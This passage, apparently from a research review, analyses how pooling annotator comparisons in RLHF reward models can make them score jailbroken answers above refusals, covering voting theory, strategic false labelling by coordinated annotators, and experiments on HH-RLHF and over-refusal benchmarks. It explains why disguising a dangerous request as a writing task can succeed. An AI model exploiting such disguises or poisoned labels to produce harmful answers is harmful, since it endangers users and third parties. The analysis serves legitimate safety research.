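For example, suppose five annotators compare a refusal, a harmful answer and a useless reply. Three rank the refusal first, the harmful answer second and the useless reply last. The other two prefer the harmful answer, then the refusal, then the useless reply. With honest labels, the refusal gets 8 points and the harmful answer 7. If the two dissenters falsely label the useless reply as better than the refusal, the refusal drops to 6 points and the harmful answer wins with 7, even though none of the labels on the harmful answer have changed.

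The majority could respond with the same tactic. If the three annotators who prefer the refusal rank the harmful answer below the useless reply, the refusal keeps its 6 points, the harmful answer falls to 4 and the useless reply rises to 5. The refusal ranks first again, but the reward model has now learned that the useless reply is better than the harmful answer, even though all five annotators actually prefer the harmful answer.

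Switching to another voting rule wouldn't entirely remove the incentive to misreport preferences. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a rule picks a winner without using chance and at least three options can win, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting, unless one voter always decides the outcome.

It is less clear that annotators could exploit this in practice. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider strategic voting a less pressing concern in RLHF than in elections, because there are so many possible responses and because the output is a set of scores, not a single winner. To benefit from voting strategically, annotators would need to know roughly how others vote and which response is the main rival, and they would need to be shown the right pairs. Crowdworkers who see a few random pairs rarely have that information, but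 an organised group or a company that supplies labels in bulk might have it. Its false labels would also be hard to detect by inspection, since each one could be the honest opinion of someone with unusual tastes. False labels can also do damage when they aren't strategic, and training experiments are needed to measure how much damage they do in practice.

### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

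The Borda count at least respects unanimity. If every annotator has a consistent ranking and prefers $a$ to $b$, then $a$ beats everything $b$ beats and also beats $b$, so it scores higher. Economists call this property Pareto optimality. However, it depends on the reward model being able to give any response any score. In reality, the model computes its scores from features of the text, so changing one score affects others.

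Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest such restriction, in which each response is a list of numerical features and its score is a weighted sum of them. Annotators score responses the same way, each with their own weights. They proved that, under this restriction, training with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a broad family of other convex losses, can reverse a preference that every annotator shares.

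Their proof uses six responses, but four are enough to demonstrate the problem. Suppose three responses have the feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A 60% majority gives the two features weights of 1 and 2, so it prefers the responses in that order. The other 40% give them weights of −1 and 0, so they prefer the reverse order. A fourth response, at (−0.001, 0.001), is nearly identical to the third. Both groups prefer it to the third, the majority because it is slightly higher on the second feature and the minority because it is slightly lower on the first. Training on equal numbers of comparisons for every pair produces weights of about 0.2 and 0.1, which give the fourth response a lower score than the third, although everyone prefers the fourth.

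*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why a reward model can fail to learn a preference that all annotators share. When annotators disagree on other comparisons, large weights increase the loss because they produce confident predictions that many labels contradict. Training therefore keeps the weights small and uses them to fit the comparisons that affect the loss most, which are those between responses that differ greatly or in ways common in the data. A unanimous verdict on two nearly identical responses hardly affects the loss, so training gives it up to fit the other comparisons better.

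A more flexible reward model isn't guaranteed to fix this. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can also fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or when it comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers of a fixed size.

They also apply the model to principles instead of people, treating each principle as one voter. On this reading, a response could score higher than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic. This would be more troubling than any of the failures above, since no trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness could justify it.

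There are two reasons to be cautious about using this to explain jailbreaks. First, the proofs show only that a reversal can happen, and they depend on pairs of responses that are almost identical. A refusal and a set of weapon instructions presumably differ a lot, so a unanimous preference between them would have a large effect on the loss. Second, a reversal doesn't require disagreement, which is only one of the things that can keep the weights small. Hollender and Kraiczy also construct a case in which a fixed limit on the size of the weights is enough to reverse one preference of a single, perfectly consistent voter.

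### Other ways to combine the comparisons

The Borda count results from the training loss, not the data, so developers could use the same comparisons to implement a different rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a model trained to predict the win share of each pair contains enough information for several well-known voting rules.

Ge and colleagues first tried replacing each pair's labels with the majority verdict. If a ranking exists that agrees with the majority on every pair, and a weighted sum of features can produce it, training on majority verdicts recovers it. But they proved that any rule that uses only majority verdicts must sometimes override unanimous preferences in the linear setting, since it can't distinguish a 51% majority from a 100% one. Their solution makes unanimous preferences binding and then fills the ranking from the top. From the responses that can feasibly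 go in each place, it chooses the one that wins the most majority contests. This rule still recovers the majority ranking when a weighted sum of features can produce it, and a computer can find its ranking efficiently. They present it as a theoretical result and didn't train a language model with it.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose a rule called maximal lotteries, which gives each response a probability instead of a score. Let $M_{ab}$ be the number of people who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the number who prefer $b$ to $a$. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $\pi$ such that

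$$\pi^{\top} M \pi' \geq 0 \quad \text{for every other set of probabilities } \pi'$$

On average, a response drawn from $\pi$ has at least as many supporters as opponents when compared with one drawn from any other lottery. If one response beats every other by a majority, $\pi$ gives it probability 1. If the majorities form a cycle, in which red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red by equal margins, each gets probability 1/3.

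Developers can approximate this rule with methods called Nash learning from human feedback, which train a policy to produce responses that people would prefer to those of an opposing policy. In the colour experiment, one such method chose blue whether or not green was available. When preferences formed a cycle, it split its answers about evenly among the colours, whereas training with an ordinary reward model settled on one arbitrary colour. The results are clear, but the experiment used one prompt, one-word answers and simulated people.

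For harmful requests, the benefit depends on why the refusal lost. In the example with the polished and clumsy harmful answers, the refusal beats each of them by three to two, so a maximal lottery always selects the refusal. In the earlier illustration, where 60% of labels follow helpfulness, a maximal lottery always selects complying, because complying wins every majority contest. Ge and colleagues' rule would also rank complying first if its features allowed it. No rule that uses only comparisons can take the tenfold harm into account, because the comparisons don't record it.

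A less drastic option is to keep the Bradley-Terry loss and change the mix or weight of the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can restore unanimity for linear reward models if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly, the distance between the two responses is the same in every pair, and at least two voters differ. Developers can equalize the distances by rescaling, but even coverage is harder and might require reweighting the data or collecting more. Unanimity can still fail when coverage is even but distances vary.

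Even under these ideal conditions, the reward model can contradict a ranking that a majority supports on every pair. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a defect, since following the majority exactly would make the model switch abruptly from one group's view to the other's as support crossed 50%. They suggest reweighting real datasets as a direction for research, but haven't shown how much data it would take or whether it works for the large networks that developers use.

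### How far the theory reaches

The Borda theorem depends on assumptions that real training doesn't meet, and some of them affect the ranking directly. One is that developers draw pairs uniformly. In the case with expected utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2, response $b$ came out ahead of $a$ because of its record against $c$. If the developer showed annotators the pair $a$ and $b$ more than 1.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, $a$ would come out ahead, even with the same annotators and preferences. Developers usually generate the responses with a model, so the kinds of responses it tends to produce partly determine which preferences count.

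The number of labels per pair also matters. If only one person labels each pair, every win share is either 0 or 1, and a response's Borda count is the number of pairs it has won. A response that wins all its comparisons then ranks first, as it would under majority rule, but each win reflects only one person's judgment. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming unlimited data. A real reward model has to pool labels from similar prompts and responses, so its rankings depend heavily on which ones it treats as similar.

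*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses that dependence. A reward model turns each prompt and response into an internal representation and computes a score from it. If two responses have the same representation, they must get the same score, whatever the annotators thought. A richer representation separates them, but it may also reveal preferences that no set of scores can fit. For example, suppose $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, and $c$ beats $a$, each with two thirds of the labels. To match these shares, each of the three score gaps would have to be $\ln 2$, but the gaps around a cycle always add to zero.

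Dong and colleagues show that the avoidable loss splits exactly into two parts, one due to merged responses and the other to mutually inconsistent preferences. In their experiments on simulated data and three real preference datasets, this loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. So making a reward model better at distinguishing responses doesn't remove the aggregation problem, and can expose more of it.

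The theorem describes only responses that annotators have compared, which is the biggest gap between the theory and jailbreaks. Dai and Fleisig point out that in an election, the candidates are fixed and voters can rank all of them. In RLHF, each annotator sees a few responses to prompts that are often hand-picked, and the reward model must then score responses to prompts that nobody has labelled. Many jailbreaks use such prompts, and the theorem applies to the scores of the responses only if the reward model extends the pooled ranking to them.

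Pooling could explain why a disguised request succeeds where a plain one fails. In the 60/40 illustration, complying ranks first only because more than half of the labels are based on helpfulness. That share can differ between kinds of prompts. In HH-RLHF, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that most prompts in the harmlessness set were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, while most in the helpfulness set were innocent questions or requests. A plain request for something dangerous resembles the prompts that annotators judged by harmlessness. If an attacker rewrites it as an ordinary writing task, it may resemble those judged by helpfulness, and the reward model may favour a full answer.

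A reward model can score a harmful answer above a refusal even when the labels don't conflict. Suppose every annotator prefers full answers for ordinary writing tasks and refusals for openly dangerous requests. If the reward model mistakes a dangerous request disguised as a writing task for an ordinary one, it will still score the harmful answer higher, which is a case of mismatched generalisation. To blame aggregation, one would have to show that the reward model identifies the request as dangerous and still ranks the harmful answer first because of the helpfulness labels.

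## Tests of whether pooled reward models prefer jailbroken answers

In 2023–24, Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how often a reward model trained on pooled comparisons scores a jailbroken answer above a refusal, which theory can't establish. They trained reward models on helpfulness labels, on harmlessness labels and on a mixture of the two, then had each model score the same pairs of answers.

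### Three reward models and 187 pairs

The labels came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, with one important change discussed below. The team started every reward model from Llama-2-7B, an open language model that Meta released in 2023, and replaced its last layer with one that outputs a score. They trained the two single-criterion models on two passes through their data and the mixed model on one, so all three received about the same amount of training.

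The test used answers that ChatGPT and Claude had given to the jailbreak prompts in Wei and colleagues' study. Each answer had a label for whether the chatbot had behaved well or badly. The team kept only the prompts on which one chatbot gave a safe answer and the other a jailbroken one, which left 187 pairs for calculating the jailbreak rate.

A reward model could get a jailbreak rate of zero just by giving every refusal a high score, so the team also measured helpfulness accuracy, which is how often a reward model agrees with annotators about which of two responses is more helpful. They measured it on HH-RLHF comparisons held back from training. The counts in this table are derived from the percentages in the paper.

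| Training labels | Jailbroken answer scored higher | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 98 of 187 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 7 of 187 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 47 of 187 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmlessness model almost always ranked the safe answer first, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The mixed model was nearly as good at judging helpfulness as the helpfulness model, but scored the jailbroken answer higher in a quarter of the pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues concluded that training a single reward model on two competing objectives is one cause of jailbreaks.

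That conclusion depends on comparing the mixed model with the harmlessness model. Relative to the helpfulness model, pooling cut failures by about half, from 98 to 47. The two single-criterion rates average 28%, so the mixed model's rate is roughly what one would expect from a compromise between them.

Nobody would deploy an assistant trained on harmlessness alone, so a more useful comparison would be another method that uses both sets of labels, such as keeping two separate scores and combining them by an explicit rule. The team mentions this option but notes that it requires knowing which criterion each label was based on, which developers often don't record. In this experiment the team did know, and had already trained both models. A rule that ranked the jailbroken answer first only when both models did so would have given a jailbreak rate of at most 3.7%. Applied to every request, that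 rule would probably have ruined helpfulness, so the result would depend on when the harmlessness score overrode the helpfulness score. Without such a baseline, it is hard to know how much of the 25.1% comes from hiding the criterion and how much would come with any compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness.

It's also surprising that the helpfulness model didn't fail more often, since the team argues that jailbroken answers are generally more helpful than refusals and so benefit from the helpfulness labels. Its result, 98 out of 187, is about what random guessing would produce. Perhaps the reward model didn't recognise many of the jailbroken answers as helpful because their form was odd, as some of Wei and colleagues' attacks demand unusual encodings or formats.

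The paper gives no confidence intervals. If the pairs are independent, a rough 95% interval is 19% to 32% for the mixed model and 2% to 8% for the harmlessness model, so the difference is very unlikely to come from the choice of pairs alone. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because Wei and colleagues tried many attacks on each request and several pairs could share the same request. They also report only one figure per reward model, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

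The way the team built the pairs could also affect the results. In every pair, the safe answer and the jailbroken answer come from different chatbots, so a reward model that favoured ChatGPT's style or Claude's would get some pairs right or wrong for reasons unrelated to safety. The selection also excludes prompts that jailbroke both chatbots, which were presumably the strongest jailbreaks.

### Relabelling half the data

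Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained their reward models on HH-RLHF's original labels. They found that a model trained on both sets could infer from the prompt which criterion applied. It scored responses to harmful prompts by harmlessness and responses to innocent prompts by helpfulness, which is roughly what a developer would want.

To keep the prompt from revealing the criterion, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion. A dangerous request was then about as likely to have a helpfulness label as a harmlessness label. The rates in the table come from this altered dataset.

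The experiment therefore shows what hidden context can do, but it doesn't give a good estimate of the effect in ordinary training data. The paper doesn't report a jailbreak rate for the original labels, which we would need to know how much pooling matters in practice. Real datasets probably fall between the experiment's data and data with no hidden context, because developers collect harmlessness labels mainly on harmful prompts, but annotators may also apply their own criteria without being asked.

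The relabelling also weakens the link to jailbreaks, which work where the plain request would fail. In the relabelled data, plain and disguised requests have the same mixture of labels, so a reward model trained on it should have trouble with both. The team didn't report scores for the plain versions of the 187 requests, so the jailbroken answers may have won because of the disguise or because the labels would have favoured a harmful answer to any wording of the request.

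GPT-3.5 was also a noisy annotator. When it labelled comparisons by the same criterion as the original annotator, the two agreed 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their crowdworkers. Its instructions for judging harm also listed "responses that are inappropriate and unhelpful" as an example of harmful behaviour, so the harmlessness labels weren't completely separate from helpfulness.

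### Giving each response a range of scores

If jailbroken answers score well because the two criteria conflict, that conflict should be detectable. A jailbroken answer should look very good by one criterion and very bad by the other, while a refusal should look mediocre or good by both. Distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, tries to detect this difference by training the reward model to output a range of scores for each response instead of one number.

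The method has two variants. In the mean-and-variance variant, the reward model outputs an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which together describe a normal distribution of scores. The chance that response $a$ beats response $b$ is the chance that a random draw from $a$'s distribution is higher than a random draw from $b$'s. When the annotator chose $a$, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

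where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. A larger spread in either response brings the predicted probability closer to one half.

The categorical variant doesn't assume a bell curve. The reward model gives a probability $p$ to each of ten evenly spaced scores $u_1, \dots, u_{10}$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is

$$-\log \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p(u_i \mid a)\, p(u_j \mid b)\, w_{ij}$$

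where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i$ is higher than $u_j$, 0 if it is lower and one half if they are equal. The team added a small bonus for spreading out the probabilities, which made training more stable.

The spread is meant to represent disagreement in the labels, not a shortage of data. If annotators split evenly over a response, its spread should stay wide no matter how many labels the developer collects.

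A developer can rank responses by the average of each distribution or by a low quantile. The team used the 0.01 quantile, the score that a response exceeds in 99% of draws. For a normal distribution this is about $\mu - 2.33\sigma$. Suppose a refusal has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a jailbroken answer has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The jailbroken answer has the higher average and should win about 69% of comparisons. But its 0.01 quantile is about −3.7, compared with −1.2 for the refusal, so the refusal ranks first under the quantile rule.

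In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The standard mixed reward model scored a response that wrote the article above one that refused. The mean-and-variance model also gave the article a higher average score, but with a wider range, so the article's low quantile fell below the refusal's.

### Whether the range picks up the conflict

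The team checked this over whole datasets with a measure called $r^2$:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}$$

$r^2$ is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. The rest is variation within each response's own range of scores, which the team attributes to hidden context. The mean-and-variance variant had an $r^2$ of 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. The categorical variant's figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

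Both variants therefore found more hidden context in the mixed data, without using information about which criterion each label followed. However, their $r^2$ values for the same labels differ greatly, so a value means little by itself. A developer who got 0.53 for a new dataset couldn't tell whether it mixed two criteria, as in the mean-and-variance result, or contained only harmlessness labels, as in the categorical result.

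The measure also doesn't separate sources of hidden context. The harmlessness labels had more unexplained variation than the helpfulness labels under both variants, which could come from differences between annotators, careless errors or GPT-3.5's mistakes. Yet the standard model trained on those harmlessness labels ranked the jailbroken answer first in only seven pairs. This suggests that disagreement among graders who apply one criterion doesn't by itself make a reward model favour jailbroken answers, but it is weak evidence against the pooled-people claim because the experiment wasn't designed to vary the annotators.

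### What the low quantile achieved

Scoring the 187 pairs by DPL's averages didn't reduce the jailbreak rate. The reduction came only from the 0.01 quantile.

| Reward model trained on both criteria | Score used | Jailbroken answer scored higher | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Single score | 47 of 187 | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Average | 57 of 187 | 30.5% | 68.4% |
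| Mean-and-variance DPL | 0.01 quantile | 38 of 187 | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Average | 60 of 187 | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL | 0.01 quantile | 25 of 187 | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The averages were worse than the standard score by 10 and 13 pairs. Differences this size could be due to chance, but there is no sign that modelling the range helps if a developer then ignores it.

The categorical variant did best, reducing failures from 47 pairs to 25. This drop is probably not due to a lucky choice of pairs. Even if the two reward models had failed on completely different pairs, a split as uneven as 47 to 25 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The mean-and-variance variant's improvement, from 47 pairs to 38, is much less certain.

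Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this as reducing jailbreaks without harming accuracy on innocent prompts. Helpfulness accuracy did fall slightly, by about two percentage points compared with the standard model, but it was measured on prompts that are mostly harmless and have little to do with refusing. A low quantile penalises any response on which the labels disagree, including a full answer to an innocent question that sounds alarming. The most worrying side effect would therefore be over-refusal, which the team didn't measure. They also reported results only for the 0.01 quantile, so the trade-off at less cautious settings is unknown.

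DPL also has to infer the spread from wins and losses, because comparisons don't record how bad an answer is. In the earlier illustration, complying wins 60% of the labels against both a partial answer and a refusal, and the partial answer wins 60% against the refusal. The mean-and-variance model can match these labels equally well by giving a very wide range to either complying or the refusal, and narrow ranges to the other two responses. At the 0.01 quantile, the first fit ranks complying last and the second ranks the refusal last.

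Comparisons with other responses have to break the tie. Suppose the data also include a rude refusal that every annotator ranks below the polite one, but that still beats complying in 40% of the labels. A polite refusal with a wide range could not beat the rude one every time if complying beats the rude one only 60% of the time, so only the wide range for complying fits. The accuracy of DPL's low quantile therefore depends on how varied the responses that annotators have compared are.

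The loss also treats the scores of the two responses as independent draws, although the same annotator judged both by the same criterion. Annotators might all prefer a well-written harmful answer to a badly written one, yet disagree strongly about whether either is acceptable. DPL can then predict the shared preference only by giving the two answers narrow score ranges or average scores that are far apart.

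Despite these reasons to doubt that the low quantile measures danger, using it removed nearly half of the failures on this dataset without any record of who used which criterion. The team didn't train a policy with any of these scores, so we don't yet know whether using the low quantile would make an assistant safer. A policy chooses among an enormous number of possible responses rather than between two fixed ones, and it could find harmful answers to which the reward model wrongly gives a narrow range.

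### Another method on the same test

In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried a different method, Pareto-optimal preference learning, on this test. It produces a large set of reward functions instead of one, in the hope that some will fit each group or criterion behind the labels.

To select a reward function from the set, the method shuffles the comparisons and works through them one at a time, discarding every candidate that ranks the pair wrongly. If no remaining candidate ranks a pair correctly, the method skips that comparison. The first comparisons have the most influence, so a shuffle that starts with harmlessness labels will tend to select a different reward function from one that starts with helpfulness labels. After many selections, the method makes small random changes to the selected functions and repeats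 the process.

For the language-model test, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues ran this process for 100 rounds with 1,000 candidates and drew 100 reward functions from the final round. Scoring each answer by its average across the 100 functions gave a jailbreak rate of 17.6% (33 pairs) and a helpfulness accuracy of 66.1%. Scoring by the 10th percentile instead gave a jailbreak rate of 15.0% (28 pairs, only three more than the best DPL result) and a helpfulness accuracy of 65.7%.

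Unlike DPL, this method reduced the jailbreak rate even with the average score. It changed only the last layer of the standard mixed reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues had trained, yet 14 fewer jailbroken answers outscored their safe alternatives. This suggests that the mixed model already had information that separated some safe answers from jailbroken ones, and that pooled training gave this information too little weight. For those pairs, a bad compromise between criteria seems a better explanation than a failure to detect the danger. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a random search over the last layer could have lowered the rate for other reasons.

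Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also tested a Bayesian method, which samples many versions of the last layer according to how well they fit the labels under the Bradley-Terry model. Its jailbreak rate was 28.3% with the average and 27.8% with the low percentile, and the low percentile reduced helpfulness accuracy to 50.4%. So using a low percentile doesn't help with every set of scores. The variation in a Bayesian sample mainly reflects how much the data leave undecided, which in a large dataset is little indication of whether the annotators conflicted.

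Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues reused the reward model from the DPL experiment and repeated its figures for the standard and DPL methods, so their results don't independently replicate it. They describe using the same kind of pairs, and very probably used the same ones, since each of their new rates corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 187. Any flaw in the pairs or in the original reward model would therefore affect both papers.

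### Reward models trained on both criteria in 2026

A more recent experiment suggests that the conflict between criteria doesn't depend on relabelling. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF and mention no relabelling. They trained each of six starting models on helpfulness labels, harmlessness labels or both, using three random seeds for each combination. The dataset is old but still matters because, by their count, developers have trained more than 501 publicly available reward models on it.

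The reward models were tested on several public benchmarks, including RewardBench. The table gives the average share of correct rankings on five sets of prompts from RewardBench. XSTest contains prompts designed to detect exaggerated caution, and Do Not Answer contains requests that a model should refuse.

| Prompts | Correct choice | Harmlessness only | Both | Helpfulness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
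| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 95.8% | 41.6% | 0.2% |
| Offensive requests | Refusal | 99.0% | 87.0% | 18.7% |
| Do Not Answer | Refusal | 88.7% | 31.2% | 11.2% |
| XSTest, unsafe | Refusal | 98.7% | 86.1% | 11.5% |
| XSTest, safe but alarming | Answer | 5.8% | 63.9% | 91.4% |

On dangerous requests, the mixed models ranked the harmful answer above the refusal more often than not. As in the DPL experiment, they fell between the two single-criterion models, and adding harmlessness labels made them much safer than models trained on helpfulness alone. They were nearly as good as the harmlessness models on offensive requests, but closer to the helpfulness models on the Do Not Answer prompts.

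Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that mixed training preserves simple habits, such as basic refusals, but damages subtler ones. The results for dangerous requests don't fit this explanation well, since refusing a dangerous request is about as simple as refusing an offensive one. A better explanation might be that the harmlessness labels include many more examples of insults than of dangerous instructions, but the study doesn't test that.

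These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that a reward model could infer the right criterion from HH-RLHF's original prompts. Model size and the choice of test prompts may explain this. The smallest mixed model in the newer SmolLM2 family, with 135 million parameters, agreed with held-out HH-RLHF labels 64.4% of the time, about six points below the single-criterion models of the same size. The largest, with 1.7 billion, reached 73.2%, within about a point of its single-criterion counterparts. It seems to have learned to satisfy both criteria on familiar prompts, but on RewardBench's dangerous requests it ranked the harmful answer first 31% of the time.

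That model's problem looks at least partly like poor generalisation. It could apply the right criterion to prompts like those in its training data, but did so less reliably on new ones. Pooling still matters in this account, because the harmlessness models had no helpfulness criterion to apply by mistake. But the conflicting labels and the unfamiliar prompt jointly cause the failure, so neither explains it alone.

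The study is recent, but its models are small. Half of them start from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and even the largest SmolLM2 model is about a quarter of the size of the Llama-2-7B model in the DPL experiment. The study shows that the conflict also appears in other model families and on other benchmarks, but not that it persists in the large reward models developers use today. Accuracy on dangerous requests rose with model size in the SmolLM2 family, from 15% to 36% to 69%, but not consistently in the GPT-2 family, where it was 38%, 47% and 44%.

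Even small reward models can do better than this. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 safety-oriented comparisons. These reached 92.3% and 94.9% on RewardBench's safety tests, which include all five sets of prompts in the table, and about 89% on its chat tests. Weighted by the number of prompts, the mixed models of Tanwar and Atanasova averaged about 63% on the same five sets. The comparison isn't controlled, because Meta had already trained the Llama models to follow instructions and the training data were different. But it shows that a model that gives a single score can handle both refusals and ordinary helpfulness reasonably well, so using a single score doesn't make the poor results on HH-RLHF unavoidable.

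Tanwar and Atanasova also didn't test jailbreak pairs or train a policy, and, like the DPL experiment, their study didn't compare plain requests with disguised versions of them. The mixed reward models failed on dangerous requests that were not jailbreak prompts, so a chatbot trained on their scores might help with such requests without being jailbroken.

Another result suggests why a mixed reward model might favor jailbroken answers. Some of the helpfulness benchmarks contain pairs in which the worse answer looks good but fails to do what the user asked. On one of these, the helpfulness models chose correctly 23% of the time, the mixed models 22% and the harmlessness models 65%. The mixed models seem to have inherited the helpfulness models' tendency to prefer answers that look helpful, which could also lead them to favor fluent jailbroken answers. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret the harmlessness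 models' result as greater robustness. However, those models also ranked the better answer first only 18% of the time on one of the easiest sets of ordinary instructions, so they may just give low scores to full, polished answers of any kind.

### Looking inside the reward models

Tanwar and Anatasova then looked for the conflict inside the networks. For each criterion, they selected the 10% of neurons most active on that criterion's data and set their activations to zero. In the harmlessness models, this cut accuracy on dangerous requests by 24 percentage points. In the helpfulness models, removing the helpfulness neurons raised accuracy on those requests by 14 points. They concluded that neurons serving one criterion often suppress the other.

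A simpler explanation for much of this pattern is that removing the neurons made the models' scores more random. The helpfulness models began with almost no correct answers on dangerous requests, so more random scores would have improved their results. On all eight safety tests, the removal moved both kinds of single-criterion model closer to the results of random guessing. Scores also shrank towards zero, as would be expected if the damage had weakened them generally.

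Their next experiment is better evidence of a conflict. The most active neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model, first from a helpfulness model and then from a harmlessness model, and checked whether the two changes moved the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction. They scored agreement as 1 and opposition as −1. On the safety tests, the average was −0.5 for shared neurons and 0.375 for random ones, so the two changes tended to move accuracy in opposite directions when they involved shared neurons. On the helpfulness tests, the averages were −0.04 and 0.09, which are too close to zero to show much.

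To find safety features, Shi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on their reward models' internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 16,384 features. They then identified the features that differed most between the chosen and rejected responses in safety data, and asked GPT-4o to rate how relevant each was to safety. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points on a five-point scale.

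This process identified 32 features with the highest safety rating. The feature that most strongly separated chosen from rejected responses was active on content that contained or promoted harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. So at least some reward models have identifiable internal features that track harmful content.

Such features could help separate the two explanations for a jailbroken answer's high score. Researchers could measure them while a reward model scores the same harmful answer to a plain request and to a disguised one. If the harm features were equally active in both cases but the model preferred the answer only when the request was disguised, that would support the pooled-objectives claim. If the disguise made the features less active, mismatched generalisation would be the better explanation.

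## Experiments that change the labels and then train a model

A badly ranked pair of answers can do harm only if a policy learns from it. Researchers therefore test the effects of conflicting or false labels by changing the preference data, training a policy on each version and comparing the policies' answers.

### Five ways to handle the same ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (November 2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison of aggregation methods. They trained language models on a single set of ratings processed in five ways.

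The raters were 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five AI-written answers on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities, such as emotional awareness. All the prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filters so that raters would see some offensive ones. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and they disagreed at least slightly on about 85% of them.

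The team then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, to favour answers that raters had found less toxic. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with the automatic scores 85% of the time. The table shows how much toxicity changed after training, combined across all seven models.

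| Handling of the ratings | Ratings kept per answer | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all | About three | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | One | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | One | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | One | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | One, for unanimous answers only | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did, and about six times as much as full consensus did. Ali and colleagues conclude that apparent noise among annotators may be an essential safety signal.

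The amount of training data could explain some of this. There are 5,475 ratings when all are kept and 1,761 after a majority vote. If raters disagreed on 85% of answers, full consensus leaves only about 260, so its poor result may be due mostly to training on a seventh of the answers rather than to the removal of disagreement.

The amount of data doesn't explain why averaging beat majority vote, since both give each answer one rating. Averaging probably leaves fewer usable comparisons than majority vote, because averages bunch up in the middle of the scale and DPO can't use two answers with the same rating. Keeping all the ratings, which gives three times as many, was only slightly better than averaging.

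Averaging also discards the disagreement. An answer that three people rate 3, 3 and 3 gets the same average as one they rate 1, 3 and 5. If preserving minority views were what made the models less toxic, averaging should have done much worse than keeping all the ratings.

Ties are a better explanation for the result. With three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no majority. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 are a three-way tie, so the team's majority vote would pick one of them at random. That may be why majority vote barely improved on using one rater's rating. Averaging uses all three ratings and is less noisy. If this is right, the experiment shows that majority vote wastes information when there are few raters and many options, but it isn't evidence that pooling people's ratings makes models unsafe.

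The raters' gender affected toxicity scores less than how their ratings were handled. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's, while models trained on all the ratings differed by 0.084 from models trained on the majority vote.

The study also includes a small test of pooled objectives. Training on toxicity ratings alone lowered toxicity by 0.243. Training on toxicity and emotional awareness together lowered it by only 0.159, about the same as training on emotional awareness alone. Pooling the criteria therefore made the reduction in toxicity a third smaller without measurably improving emotional awareness, on which all three kinds of model scored about equally. The two criteria sometimes conflict, since raters also found 21% of the emotionally aware answers toxic. These results are some of the better evidence that a conflict between criteria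 can affect the trained policy.

The experiment measured toxicity, though, not resistance to jailbreaks. A method could do well in it and make no difference to jailbreaks, or even make them easier. The raters' instructions defined toxicity as rude, disrespectful or threatening language, or attacks on particular groups. A polite explanation of how to build a weapon would score well on that definition. The team also started from "uncensored" models, which developers had trained or altered not to refuse, and a jailbreak only makes sense for a model that normally refuses.

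### Preference data from several models

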